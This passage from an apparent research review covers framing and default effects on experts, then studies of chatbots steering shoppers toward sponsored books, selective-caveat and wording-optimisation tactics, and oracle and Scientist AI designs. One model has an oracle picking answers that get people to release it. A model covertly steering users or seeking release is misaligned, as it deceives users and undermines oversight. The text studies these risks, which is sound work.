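| All citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Belgian politicians | 41% | 83% | 42 points |
| Belgian citizens | 32% | 74% | 42 points |
| Canadian politicians | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Canadian citizens | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Israeli politicians | 53% | 69% | 16 points |
| Israeli citizens | 39% | 66% | 27 points |

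The small overall difference between politicians and citizens could easily be due to chance, as could the weaker effect in Israel, where only 29 politicians took part. The politicians were older than the citizens and more often men, but Sheffer and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared the politicians with citizens of similar age and the same gender. The study is too small to rule out a somewhat weaker framing effect among politicians, but it makes immunity very unlikely.

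Education and work experience don't seem to help much either. In *Choice in politics*, Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015) gave the structure of the disease problem to three economic policy problems: a bailout for a European Union country, a trade agreement and the loss of jobs in an industry. They compared 59 people who had at least five years of university and some work experience with 68 who did not. The table gives the share who chose the risky option in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

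| Problem | Highly qualified | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Bailout | 23% → 75% | 27% → 55% |
| Trade agreement | 23% → 59% | 37% → 41% |
| Jobs | 30% → 41% | 15% → 54% |

The average shift was 33 points among the highly qualified and 24 among the others. Each cell had too few people for the differences between groups to be reliable, but there is no sign that qualifications reduced the shift. Few participants were public officials, so "highly qualified" here means having the background recruiters look for, rather than experience arranging bailouts.

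Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, gave professionals in Norway problems adapted to their own work. In the first experiment, 271 financial advisers at a trade union considered a pension investment. In the next two, 237 people at a local government organisation and 239 at a hospital, nearly all of them leaders, considered layoffs. In the fourth, 590 employees and leaders from many organisations considered a problem about salary negotiations. Each person saw both frames, in random order, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe plan) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

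The loss frame made people more willing to take the risk in all four experiments, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points on the scale. This is 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 7 or 8 percentage points if the choice is otherwise evenly split. On average, every group still leaned towards the safe plan in both frames. It made no clear difference whether people were deciding for themselves or for a client or colleague.

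These shifts are much smaller than the politicians', but expertise is probably not the reason. The mixed group in the fourth experiment, whose problem had no particular link to their jobs, shifted by about as much as the professionals. Seeing both frames one after the other may have reduced the effect, as it seemed to when McKenzie and colleagues tested the disease problem this way.

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, after correction for the number of tests. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, point out that this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because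 most of the treatments had no detectable effect on anyone. Among the 28 treatments that significantly affected the public, they found that elites responded differently to 12.

The count includes cases where elites responded more strongly than the public, so it doesn't show that elites resisted those 12 treatments. Selecting treatments that significantly affected the public also includes some whose effects were overestimated by chance, which makes the gap look larger. The comparisons involving well-established psychological biases are more relevant to an adviser. Before correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed in 5 of these 24 comparisons and in 27 of the other 66. Elites therefore seem to respond more like the public when a bias is well established.

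### Accountability to voters

Mayiwar cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people who expect to justify a decision are often better at resisting bias. Politicians are a good group to test this on, because they answer to voters and researchers can remind them of that. Sheffer and colleagues did this in a problem about extending a loan programme, telling some participants that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote.

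Sheffer and colleagues' most useful test of accountability was a choice between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. Some participants read that the first plan was the status quo, and others that the second was. Among 377 politicians, 69% chose the 3% plan when it was the status quo and 34% when it was not, a difference of 35 points. Among citizens, the difference was 28 points. When the problem emphasised accountability, 65% of politicians chose the status quo, compared with 70% when it did not, which was not a significant difference. For citizens, the figure was 64% either way.

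In the disease problem, accountability had no consistent effect on risk-taking. With it, the share of politicians choosing the gamble fell from 65% to 45% in Belgium and rose from 52% to 68% in Canada. Both samples were small, so the changes may well be noise.

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States. The frame again changed their choices. A reminder of democratic accountability made them more willing to take risks, but only if they were interested in seeking re-election. The reminder therefore changed their preferences rather than making them ignore the wording. It could also give an honest adviser another lever, because "the election is next month" may be true but irrelevant to which programme is better.

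Accountability could also make people easier to steer if it rewards choices that are easy to defend. Simonson found stronger decoy and compromise effects among people who expected to justify their choices. Mayiwar cites a 2022 study by Dorison and Heller in which people trusted decision-makers more, and thought them better leaders, when the decision-makers' choices followed the gain or loss frame. A politician who makes the same choice under both frames may therefore be trusted less and seen as a worse leader.

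### Defaults in hospital software

Hospital doctors order many tests and drugs on electronic forms, some of which have boxes already ticked. These forms are a demanding test of whether defaults influence experts, because doctors are trained, make these choices as part of their daily work and can untick a box with almost no effort.

One hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after platelet transfusions to check whether they had worked. The count was already an option on the order form, and doctors ordered it for 7% of patients. When the hospital preselected it, orders rose to 59.4%. The researchers then switched the default back to check that it had caused the change, and orders fell to 7.5%. This suggests that the preselected box had not taught doctors that the count was important, since many would then have kept ordering it.

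Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed this study and 17 others. The table shows some of the changes in defaults they found.

| Change to the form | Orders before | Orders after |
|---|---|---|
| Platelet count preselected after platelet transfusion | 7.0% | 59.4% |
| Red blood cell test preselected after red cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% |
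| Breathing test preselected for asthma admissions | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash added to admission orders | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Heart monitoring no longer preselected | 79.1% | 21.3% |

All nine of the default changes in the review improved care by the researchers' own measures, though publication bias may partly explain this. Raban and colleagues rated only one of the 18 studies as having a low risk of bias, and neither that study nor the only randomised trial changed a default. Most of the evidence therefore compares orders before and after a change, when new guidelines or staff training could also have made a difference. The platelet study is more convincing because coincidence would have to explain two changes in opposite directions.

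Giving doctors more information worked less reliably. Four of the studies displayed the prices of tests or scans when doctors ordered them, and two of those, including the randomised trial, found no overall change in orders.

A doctor might reasonably leave a cheap blood test ticked because it does little harm. Opioid painkillers are a better test of whether defaults affect decisions that doctors take seriously, since too many doses can lead to misuse and too few can leave a patient in pain. In October 2020, researchers at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, lowered the default opioid prescription from 30 doses to 12 for teenagers and young adults having their tonsils removed. They deliberately did not announce the change. The share of prescriptions for exactly 12 doses rose by 45.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29.2%.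 Patients did not report worse pain control.

A year later, Chua, Thorne and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons (*Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, 2023). None had noticed the change, although ten had written prescriptions for 12 doses. Several of those ten wrongly believed that the new default had not affected how much they prescribed. One senior surgeon accepted that it had changed their prescribing, but "not with my knowledge".

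The surgeons gave familiar explanations for why defaults work. Some said they were in a hurry between operations, and others took the preset number as a sign of what was appropriate. Another senior surgeon did not feel influenced by such settings but thought busy trainees relied heavily on them. Yet three of the five senior surgeons had written at least one 12-dose prescription, so seniority gave at best partial protection.

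The interviews are weaker evidence than the prescriptions, because surgeons may have forgotten what they noticed a year earlier and the interviewer had led the original study. But surgeons who had noticed the change would have had little reason to hide it. Most supported it once they knew, especially when they heard that the number 12 came from data on how many doses patients took. Experts can therefore be steered without noticing and still approve of the result, so their approval is poor evidence that they weren't steered.

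Other hospitals have had less uniform results. Guilcher, Cimino and colleagues (2023), in *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, describe one change of default after which the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. In another study, a new default raised the share of prescriptions that followed guidelines from 12% to 31% at one organisation, but the share stayed at 44% at a second. Raban and colleagues include a study in which a new default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for that number from 20.6% to 43.3% but did not change the average number prescribed.

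### Philosophers and economists

Philosophers who study ethics spend much of their time comparing cases and asking whether the differences between them matter. They should be well placed to notice that the order of two cases does not. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by showing moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios concerned three well-known questions:

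- whether it is worse to cause harm as a means to an end than as a side effect
- whether it is worse to do harm than to allow it
- whether people deserve more blame when bad luck makes the result of their action worse

The order affected all three groups by a similar amount. It also substantially changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more worrying than an inconsistent answer about one case, because people apply principles to many other cases.

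Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), tested philosophers on a version of the disease problem and on the trolley problem, which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, and were no less susceptible than academics in other fields. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think of other versions of the case or other ways to describe it did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew about the trolley problem or framing effects, or who said they were experts on the issues being tested.

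Participants in these studies read every scenario, so the order must have affected their judgement. In a long list, order can also affect what experts read. In *It's Good to be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2015) studied a weekly email in which the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, announces new economics papers. The list's order was effectively random, so papers at the top were no better on average. They still found that the first paper was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and later cited.

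Among papers below the first, a lower position reduced views and downloads but not citations, although the last paper did somewhat better on all three. The pattern also appeared among readers at academic institutions. Feenberg and colleagues think that busy readers skim the first few papers and stop, much as people do with search results. Economists can only cite work they know about, so an arbitrary position in an email can affect which research gets credit, even if readers don't think the first paper is better.

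### When experience does help

The best contrary evidence also comes from economists. *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (Gächter, Orzen and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on registration for a conference that the researchers were organising. Registration cost $50 more after 10 July. The researchers emailed everyone who had submitted a paper, describing the difference to some as a discount for registering early and to others as a penalty for registering late. The 120 recipients, most of them experimental economists, did not know they were in an experiment.

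| Group | Registered early, "discount" | Registered early, "penalty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students (45 people) | 67% | 93% | 26 points |
| Senior researchers (75 people) | 88% | 81% | −7 points |

The word "penalty" made a significant difference to the students but not to their seniors. By a rough calculation, the effect on senior researchers could be anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 10, so the result is good evidence that they responded less than the students did. It doesn't show that expertise in economics was the reason, because senior researchers are also older and better paid, and have registered for many more conferences.

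Practice at the particular task is a plausible explanation. Gächter and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist John List, who found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much less reluctant than novices to exchange an item they had just been given. A similar reluctance is one reason people keep defaults. Both the traders and the senior researchers had often made the same kind of choice with their own money. However, Vis and Stolwijk's *In ‘A League of Their Own?’* notes that other research has found no such benefit from experience.

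Some kinds of expertise may protect people from one bias but not another. Vis and Stolwijk describe a study in which Dutch members of parliament were less likely than students to exaggerate very small probabilities, but their willingness to take risks still depended on whether the outcomes were gains or losses.

Knowing the particular options seems to protect people from these effects more than general education or seniority does. Basketball experts were less affected by framing in basketball but not in medicine, and search rankings and decoys had less influence on people who already knew the candidates or the wines. Knowledge was not randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, but the results would make sense if frames, rankings and defaults have most influence when people are unsure what is normal or what they want, since familiarity with the options can remove that uncertainty.

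This would also explain why politicians and doctors remain susceptible in their own fields. They learn facts in their training, but the hardest choices often depend on value judgments they may never have had to make. An oncologist can know the survival figures for lung cancer and still have no firm view on how much risk of early death is worth accepting for a better chance of surviving five years.

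## How far can an AI steer people while keeping to the facts?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a wording, an order or a default in advance and showed it to everyone in a group. A chatbot can write a new answer for each person, use several levers at once and change its approach when the person objects. The most useful measurements of how much this adds come from studies of shopping, where researchers can observe what people choose as well as what they think.

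### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers chose a random fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them without telling most of the readers. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the rest on average, and a reader unaffected by the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

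Each reader used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 readers in each.

| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Put them at the top of each page of results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | Listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | Also had instructions to persuade readers to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
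| Chatbot, persuasion with disclosure | Same instructions, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, subtle persuasion | Had instructions to persuade without readers noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement had little effect. The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and the search engine's 22.4% was not clearly above 20%. Placement may matter less here than on a long page of search results because people looking for a book to read are willing to browse.

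Telling the chatbot to persuade added 34 points to the effect of placement. Results did not differ significantly between the five models used, which were leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Disclosure lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not significant either.

The detection score is the proportion of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who reported no bias were given a zero. Most readers scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. The score may understate awareness in the disclosure group, because readers who saw a label might not have thought of it as bias.

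The researchers then offered each reader a dollar in place of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of readers in each of the five groups kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, since the readers it had persuaded valued their books as much as the other readers did.

The result also suggests that few readers cared much which book they got. Books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar. People with weak preferences are easy to steer, so we shouldn't expect a 34-point shift when someone is choosing a surgeon.

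When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was 3.2 points with placement by a chatbot and an insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine.

### Which tactics need a false statement?

Salvi and colleagues instructed the chatbots to persuade but did not require them to be honest. Tests such as *JANUS* (2026) examine how such a goal distorts answers based on facts. Salvi's team coded the book descriptions for eleven tactics and compared sponsored books with the others. The table gives the main results for the ordinary persuasion group, with a judgement of whether an honest adviser could use each tactic.

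| Tactic | Use for sponsored books, compared with others | Open to an honest adviser? |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 points | Mostly, as opinion |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | +65 points | Yes, if the link is real |
| Claims about reputation that the catalogue could not confirm | +43 points | Only with other evidence |
| Citing popularity | +33 points | Yes, if accurate |
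| Demonstrably false praise | +3 points | No |
| Caveats and warnings | −55 points | Yes, if accurate |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 points | Yes |

The tactics most closely associated with success made rival books less appealing. Other things equal, a conversation was about 21 percentage points more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats only to rivals than when it treated all the books alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for linking sponsored books to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. A reader who was already interested in a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it.

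None of these three tactics requires a lie, but they can still change which facts the reader gets. For example, a chatbot might warn that one book starts slowly without mentioning that the sponsored one does too. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, which left room for extra information. Truthful placement raised the share of sponsored choices to about 7 points above chance, and unrestricted persuasion raised it to 41 points above. The 34-point difference therefore combines presentation, omission and some invention, and the study can't separate them. An adviser who described every book with equal completeness and accuracy would probably have an effect between 7 and 41 points.

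Misleading truths seem to help persuaders. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) coded messages from people and AI systems trying to persuade someone to pick a particular answer. In one analysis that controlled for other tactics, the odds of success were 1.58 times as high when persuaders used statements that were technically true but misleading. But in another analysis only flattery predicted success, and coders often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

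### A framing experiment with checked facts

A smaller study comes closer to isolating the effect of truthful framing. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, asked 529 people to imagine choosing an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. Each person saw four options that matched their stated preferences about equally well. Two also had a verified environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate. A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option, and the study varied only how the explanations treated the environmental feature.

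| Explanation of the two greener options | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the feature | 51% |
| Named the feature plainly | 54% |
| Described the feature as a benefit | 69% |
| Said that other customers had chosen the option for the feature | 67% |

Naming the feature made almost no difference, but describing it as a benefit added another 15 points. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 3 to 27 points. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels. People who read about the benefit also found the decision easier and were as satisfied with it as everyone else.

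A second language model judged that the verified feature supported 99.2% of the environmental explanations, and two human checkers agreed with nearly all the verdicts they reviewed. This standard was fairly generous. One explanation described a certified hotel as "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", which is much more than the certificate establishes. A strict fact-checker would probably have rejected some of the wording that produced the 15 points.

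The last row is weaker evidence about honest advice. Halimeh and colleagues prompted the model to describe what similar customers had done, but they report no customer data to support those descriptions. Participants also had little other information, since the options had fictional brand names and no prices or ratings. Fifteen points is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the effect of truthful framing when people are nearly indifferent, but it is probably too high for most other decisions.

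### Where the AI's summary appears

Websites increasingly put an AI summary above the material it summarises. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products on a five-point scale. Everyone read the seller's description first. Some then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and others read the reviews before the summary. Everyone rated the product after each step.

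The summary had more influence when it came first, especially if it was negative. The researchers' model implies that a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when it came before the reviews and 0.6 when it came after them. A positive summary raised ratings by only 0.3 points when it came before and 0.2 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

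These figures measure the change immediately after reading the summary. Part of the difference may arise because people who have already read four reviews have less to learn. The researchers also created the positive and negative versions by reversing the judgements in Amazon's own summaries, so one version in each pair did not reflect the original. The experiment provides evidence about the effect of position, but not about the effect of an accurate summary.

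Participants often failed to notice what had influenced them. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people imitation search pages about disputed health topics. The content of the AI summary mattered more than its position. Compared with no summary, one stressing benefits or harms shifted attitudes in that direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top added between 0.10 and 0.17. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

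*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested biased AI search results on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The results favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew something about ranked-choice voting were less affected by both, much like the better-informed participants in the search-ranking experiments.

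Xu and colleagues found that summaries often influenced people more if they trusted AI, while *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that prior trust weakened the effect of biased information. Both studies also changed which arguments people read, so their main effects are closer to selective disclosure than to rewording.

### A model of framing and evidence

An adviser can sometimes choose what evidence the client will see as well as how to describe it. Economists study the choice of evidence as Bayesian persuasion. The adviser sets a rule in advance for how the evidence will depend on the facts, the client knows the rule, and the adviser reports the result honestly. As *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) points out, this can influence even a client who fully understands the adviser's motives.

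In the model by Dütting and colleagues, framing sets what the client believes before seeing the evidence. How much framing matters depends on whether the adviser must use an existing test or can choose a new one.

Suppose an operation would help 33% of patients, and a patient accepts it if the chance of benefit seems to be at least 50%. The clinic earns a fee for each operation. Its test is positive for every patient the operation would help and for half of those it would not. If a patient starts with belief b, the belief after a positive result is:

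b / (b + ½ × (1 − b))

A patient who starts at 33% ends up at 49.6% after a positive test and refuses the operation. If the clinic's brochure raises the starting belief to 34%, the same result brings the patient to 50.7%, and the patient accepts. The test is positive for 66.5% of patients (33% plus half of the other 67%), so a one-point change in belief raises the share having the operation from zero to 66.5%. The arithmetic follows Dütting and colleagues' example of a prosecutor and a judge.

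Now suppose the clinic can also choose the test. It can choose one that gives a positive result to more patients who won't benefit, as long as a patient who tests positive still has a 50% chance of benefiting. If b is the share of all patients who will benefit (here 0.33) and q is the share of the others who test positive, the highest q the clinic can use is b / (1 − b). The share having the operation is then 0.33 + 0.67 × q.

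| Patient's starting belief | Operations with the original test | Operations with the best test for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 66.0% |
| 34% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
| 40% | 66.5% | 77.7% |

With the original, fixed test, the framing makes all its difference at a single threshold, and improving it further has no effect. If the clinic chooses the test, it does well even without the brochure, and each improvement in the framing brings a modest gain. The second case is easier to plan for because a small mistake about what patients believe loses the clinic little, whereas with the original test the same mistake could lose it every operation.

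The jump is so large because every patient in the example has the same belief and the same threshold, unlike real patients. The model also covers only framings that change beliefs. A patient who already accepts the 33% figure has no belief left to correct, but may still respond differently to "33 benefit" and "67 do not".

### Searching for the best wording

A language model can generate many framings, estimate how people would respond to each and revise the best ones. Dütting and colleagues built such a system for an imaginary outdoor clothing brand. One model wrote slogans and product descriptions, another estimated what target customers would believe after reading them, and a third scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. An ordinary optimisation program then calculated which products the brand should discount, since customers can take a discount as a sign of quality.

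The system improved on its starting text, which came from the clothing company Patagonia. But the researchers measured success by an AI's estimate of customers' beliefs, and the study involved no purchases. They compared the estimates with the judgements of 55 people for only one text, and GPT-5.2 came very close to the human average. This makes the method plausible but doesn't show how many people an optimised slogan would persuade.

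The system could also trade accuracy for profit, because each slogan's score was the brand's expected payoff multiplied by the slogan's accuracy score. A slogan with a payoff of 10 and an accuracy of 0.8 scores 8, which beats a fully accurate slogan with a payoff of 7. An honest adviser would have to reject the first slogan.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of AI answers on 120 people. A program rewrote the answers to make them more influential, with a penalty for changing the meaning. Answers that appealed to authority scored 0.58 on an index of compliance, trust and emotional reaction, compared with 0.22 for neutral answers. This is weak evidence about honest steering, because the researchers devised the index and an appeal to authority usually adds a claim to the answer.

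A company with real users can test wordings on them, so it doesn't need an AI estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in an evenly split choice, it would need about 39,000 people for each of two wordings, or 78,000 in total. A doctor who advised 500 patients a year would take more than 150 years to see that many, while a popular chatbot could reach that number very quickly.

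The gain from testing depends on how much the effects of different wordings vary. Suppose the effects of 100 truthful wordings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. We would expect the best to beat the average by about 5 points and the worst to fall short by as much, so an AI could steer people by about 10 points through wording alone. An experiment that compared two of the 100 at random would usually find a difference of only 2 or 3 points.

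### Learning about each person, and repeating the advice

Researchers were using people's choices to learn how to steer them before today's chatbots existed. In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple laboratory tasks. They then trained a second program to push the network's choices towards a target, and found that it could also influence real people. The second program did this by controlling what people experienced during the task, such as which of their choices were rewarded, without using language.

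Users tell a chatbot what they want and why they are hesitating, which gives it far more to learn from. In the book experiment, the chatbots used readers' stated tastes to present sponsored books as a good fit. The experiment didn't test whether chatbots could also learn that a particular person responds more to losses than gains, or usually takes the first option, because each reader had only one session.

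Repeated conversations could strengthen an AI's influence or make people more suspicious. Asif and colleagues report that people who had received three or more manipulative answers returned to their earlier behaviour 28% more slowly, though the study's weaknesses apply to this result too.

Even small effects per conversation can add up when an AI has many users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. If presentation moved 2 in 100 of those people from one candidate to another, the first candidate would lose about 0.26 points of the total vote, and the margin between the two would change by about half a point. Human advisers have different slants that partly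 cancel out, but a slant in one popular model would affect all its users in the same direction.

The same study gives a reason not to discourage people from asking AI about politics. In its randomised trials, with 2,858 participants, conversations with AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

### Why the levers do not add up

The effects of wording, order, defaults and decoys can't simply be added up to estimate what an AI could do with all of them, because the total can exceed 100%. Switching from an opt-in to an opt-out default moved yes-or-no choices by an average of 27 percentage points, and the wording of the disease problem had an effect of about the same size in Many Labs. If 50% of people chose an option to begin with, adding both effects would give 104%.

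Different levers may also move the same people. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are undecided and the rest have firm views. A new wording alone wins over 20 of the undecided clients, and a default on its own also wins over 20. Using both could win over 20 to 40, depending on how much the two groups overlap. They are likely to overlap when both levers work in the same way. For example, a default that people take as a recommendation may add very little if the adviser has already recommended the option.

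Sometimes two levers do more together than their separate effects would suggest. In the clinic example, patients accept the operation only if their starting belief is at least 33.3%. A brochure change that raises this belief from 33.0% to 33.2% does not change their decision, and neither does another change of the same size on its own. Together, the two changes raise the belief to 33.4%, and 66.5% of patients accept.

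The experiments on AI summaries had mixed results. In the study by Wang and colleagues, reading the summary first increased a negative summary's influence by about 0.9 points on the five-point scale, but a positive summary's by only about 0.1. Xu and colleagues found no significant interaction between a summary's position and whether it stressed benefits or harms. Their position effects were small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

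### An experiment on strictly truthful steering

The book experiment could measure the steering range of truthful answers with a few changes:

1. Before the experiment, researchers list the material facts about each option. Every answer must include all of them.
2. They pick a target option at random for each participant, and tell the AI to steer towards it, steer away from it or simply help.
3. A checker who doesn't know the target rejects any answer that omits a listed fact or makes an unsupported claim. Participants see only answers that pass.
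4. Participants make a choice with real consequences, then answer questions about the facts.

Subtracting the share of people who chose the target in the "away" group from the share in the "towards" group would give an estimate of the steering range. Comparing each of these groups with the group that the AI simply helped would show how much each kind of steering changed people's choices relative to ordinary advice. People's answers to the questions about the facts would show whether the AI had misled them with true statements. If people in the "towards" group chose the target more often and had more false beliefs about it, some of the steering would be paltering.

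If the list of facts is too short, the AI can steer people by adding favourable details, and if it is too long, people may not read the answer. Researchers could also test a version that gives every option the same facts and the same number of words, which would remove the advantage that sponsored books got from longer descriptions.

If the AI tries many wordings, the researchers should select the best ones with one group of people and measure their effect on another, because the selected wordings may have done well partly by luck. Detecting a 5-point difference around an even split would take about 1,600 people per group. Detecting an interaction of the same size between two levers would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,000 in all.

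The researchers should repeat the experiment with decisions that people care about, such as pensions or medical treatment, and include people who already know the options well. The result would still be a minimum estimate of how far an AI can steer people while keeping to the facts, because another model might find a truthful presentation that steers them further.

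## When does an AI adviser slant its presentation, and does it need a goal to do so?

The chatbots that sold sponsored books had instructions to promote them. An AI system could also slant its answers without instructions, either because training left it with an objective of its own or out of habit. AI safety researchers have worried mainly about objectives, since a system that pursued a particular outcome could slant every answer towards it.

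### An adviser that can only answer questions

Some researchers have proposed confining a powerful AI, which they call an oracle, so that it can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world, because people act on its answers. In their basic model, the oracle picks one answer from a list. At least one answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the largest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore gives such an answer, and the model doesn't require that answer to be false.

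An oracle can influence readers this way when it can choose what it says, knows how they will respond, and has an objective that depends on what they do. An oracle that tells only the truth can still choose how to present it.

An adviser can put six facts in 720 orders. If each fact has one positive and one negative wording, each order has 64 versions, so the adviser can choose among 46,080 truthful answers that contain the same facts.

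One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, removes most of this freedom because it can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". In their example, people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 different answers. The oracle's reward must also depend only on the next answer, because otherwise it could combine several harmless answers into a harmful series.

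Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the objective:

1. People ask the oracle to predict a quantity F, such as a share price in three months.
2. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer o from everyone, waits for the true value and gives the oracle a score such as −(F − o)².
3. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

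The oracle can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The drawback is that it predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

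### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of pursuing goals. Its training objective would have a single best solution, and more computing power would bring the system closer to that solution. It could also make predictions about an imagined world that it does not affect, much as the counterfactual oracle does.

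A follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develops this into a formal argument. Its central requirement is that training never rewards or selects a version of the system for what its predictions cause once people use them. This rules out training on users' reactions, as well as saving several versions and keeping the one that performed best after release. The system may still predict the effects of its own answers, but those effects never feed back into the same training run.

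Today's chatbots don't meet this requirement. Developers first train them to imitate human writing, including writing by people with something to sell, and then reward them for answers that human evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues argue that both steps encourage answers that steer the user.

A predictor trained without a stake in outcomes might still turn out dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

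P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Among predictors that fit the training data about equally well, some share would be dangerous if training had not favoured any. R is the largest such share at any level of fit, and C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but only argue that R and C are small. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which a predictor is unlikely to make by chance.

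### Does this reply cover wording and order?

The reply is convincing for the probabilities themselves. In the lung cancer example, a good predictor gives a surgical patient a 34% chance of being alive after five years and a 66% chance of being dead. Training for accuracy does not reward distorting either number.

An accuracy score also gives the system no reason to prefer one wording over the other. Suppose the patient survives. By the squared-error score, a forecast of 34% for survival loses (1 − 0.34)² = 0.44, and a forecast of 66% for death loses (0 − 0.66)² = 0.44. The score therefore neither rewards nor penalises a slanted wording, so the choice of wording depends on whatever else influences the system.

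Whether an AI adviser slants its presentation depends on how the predicted probability is put into words. A fixed template that always reports the chance of survival has no stake in the patient's decision, but it still frames every answer positively. If a chatbot trained on human ratings writes the sentence, the predictor's lack of a stake doesn't carry over to the wording. The argument that the predictor has no stake in the result therefore covers presentation only if the same is true of whatever chooses the wording and order.

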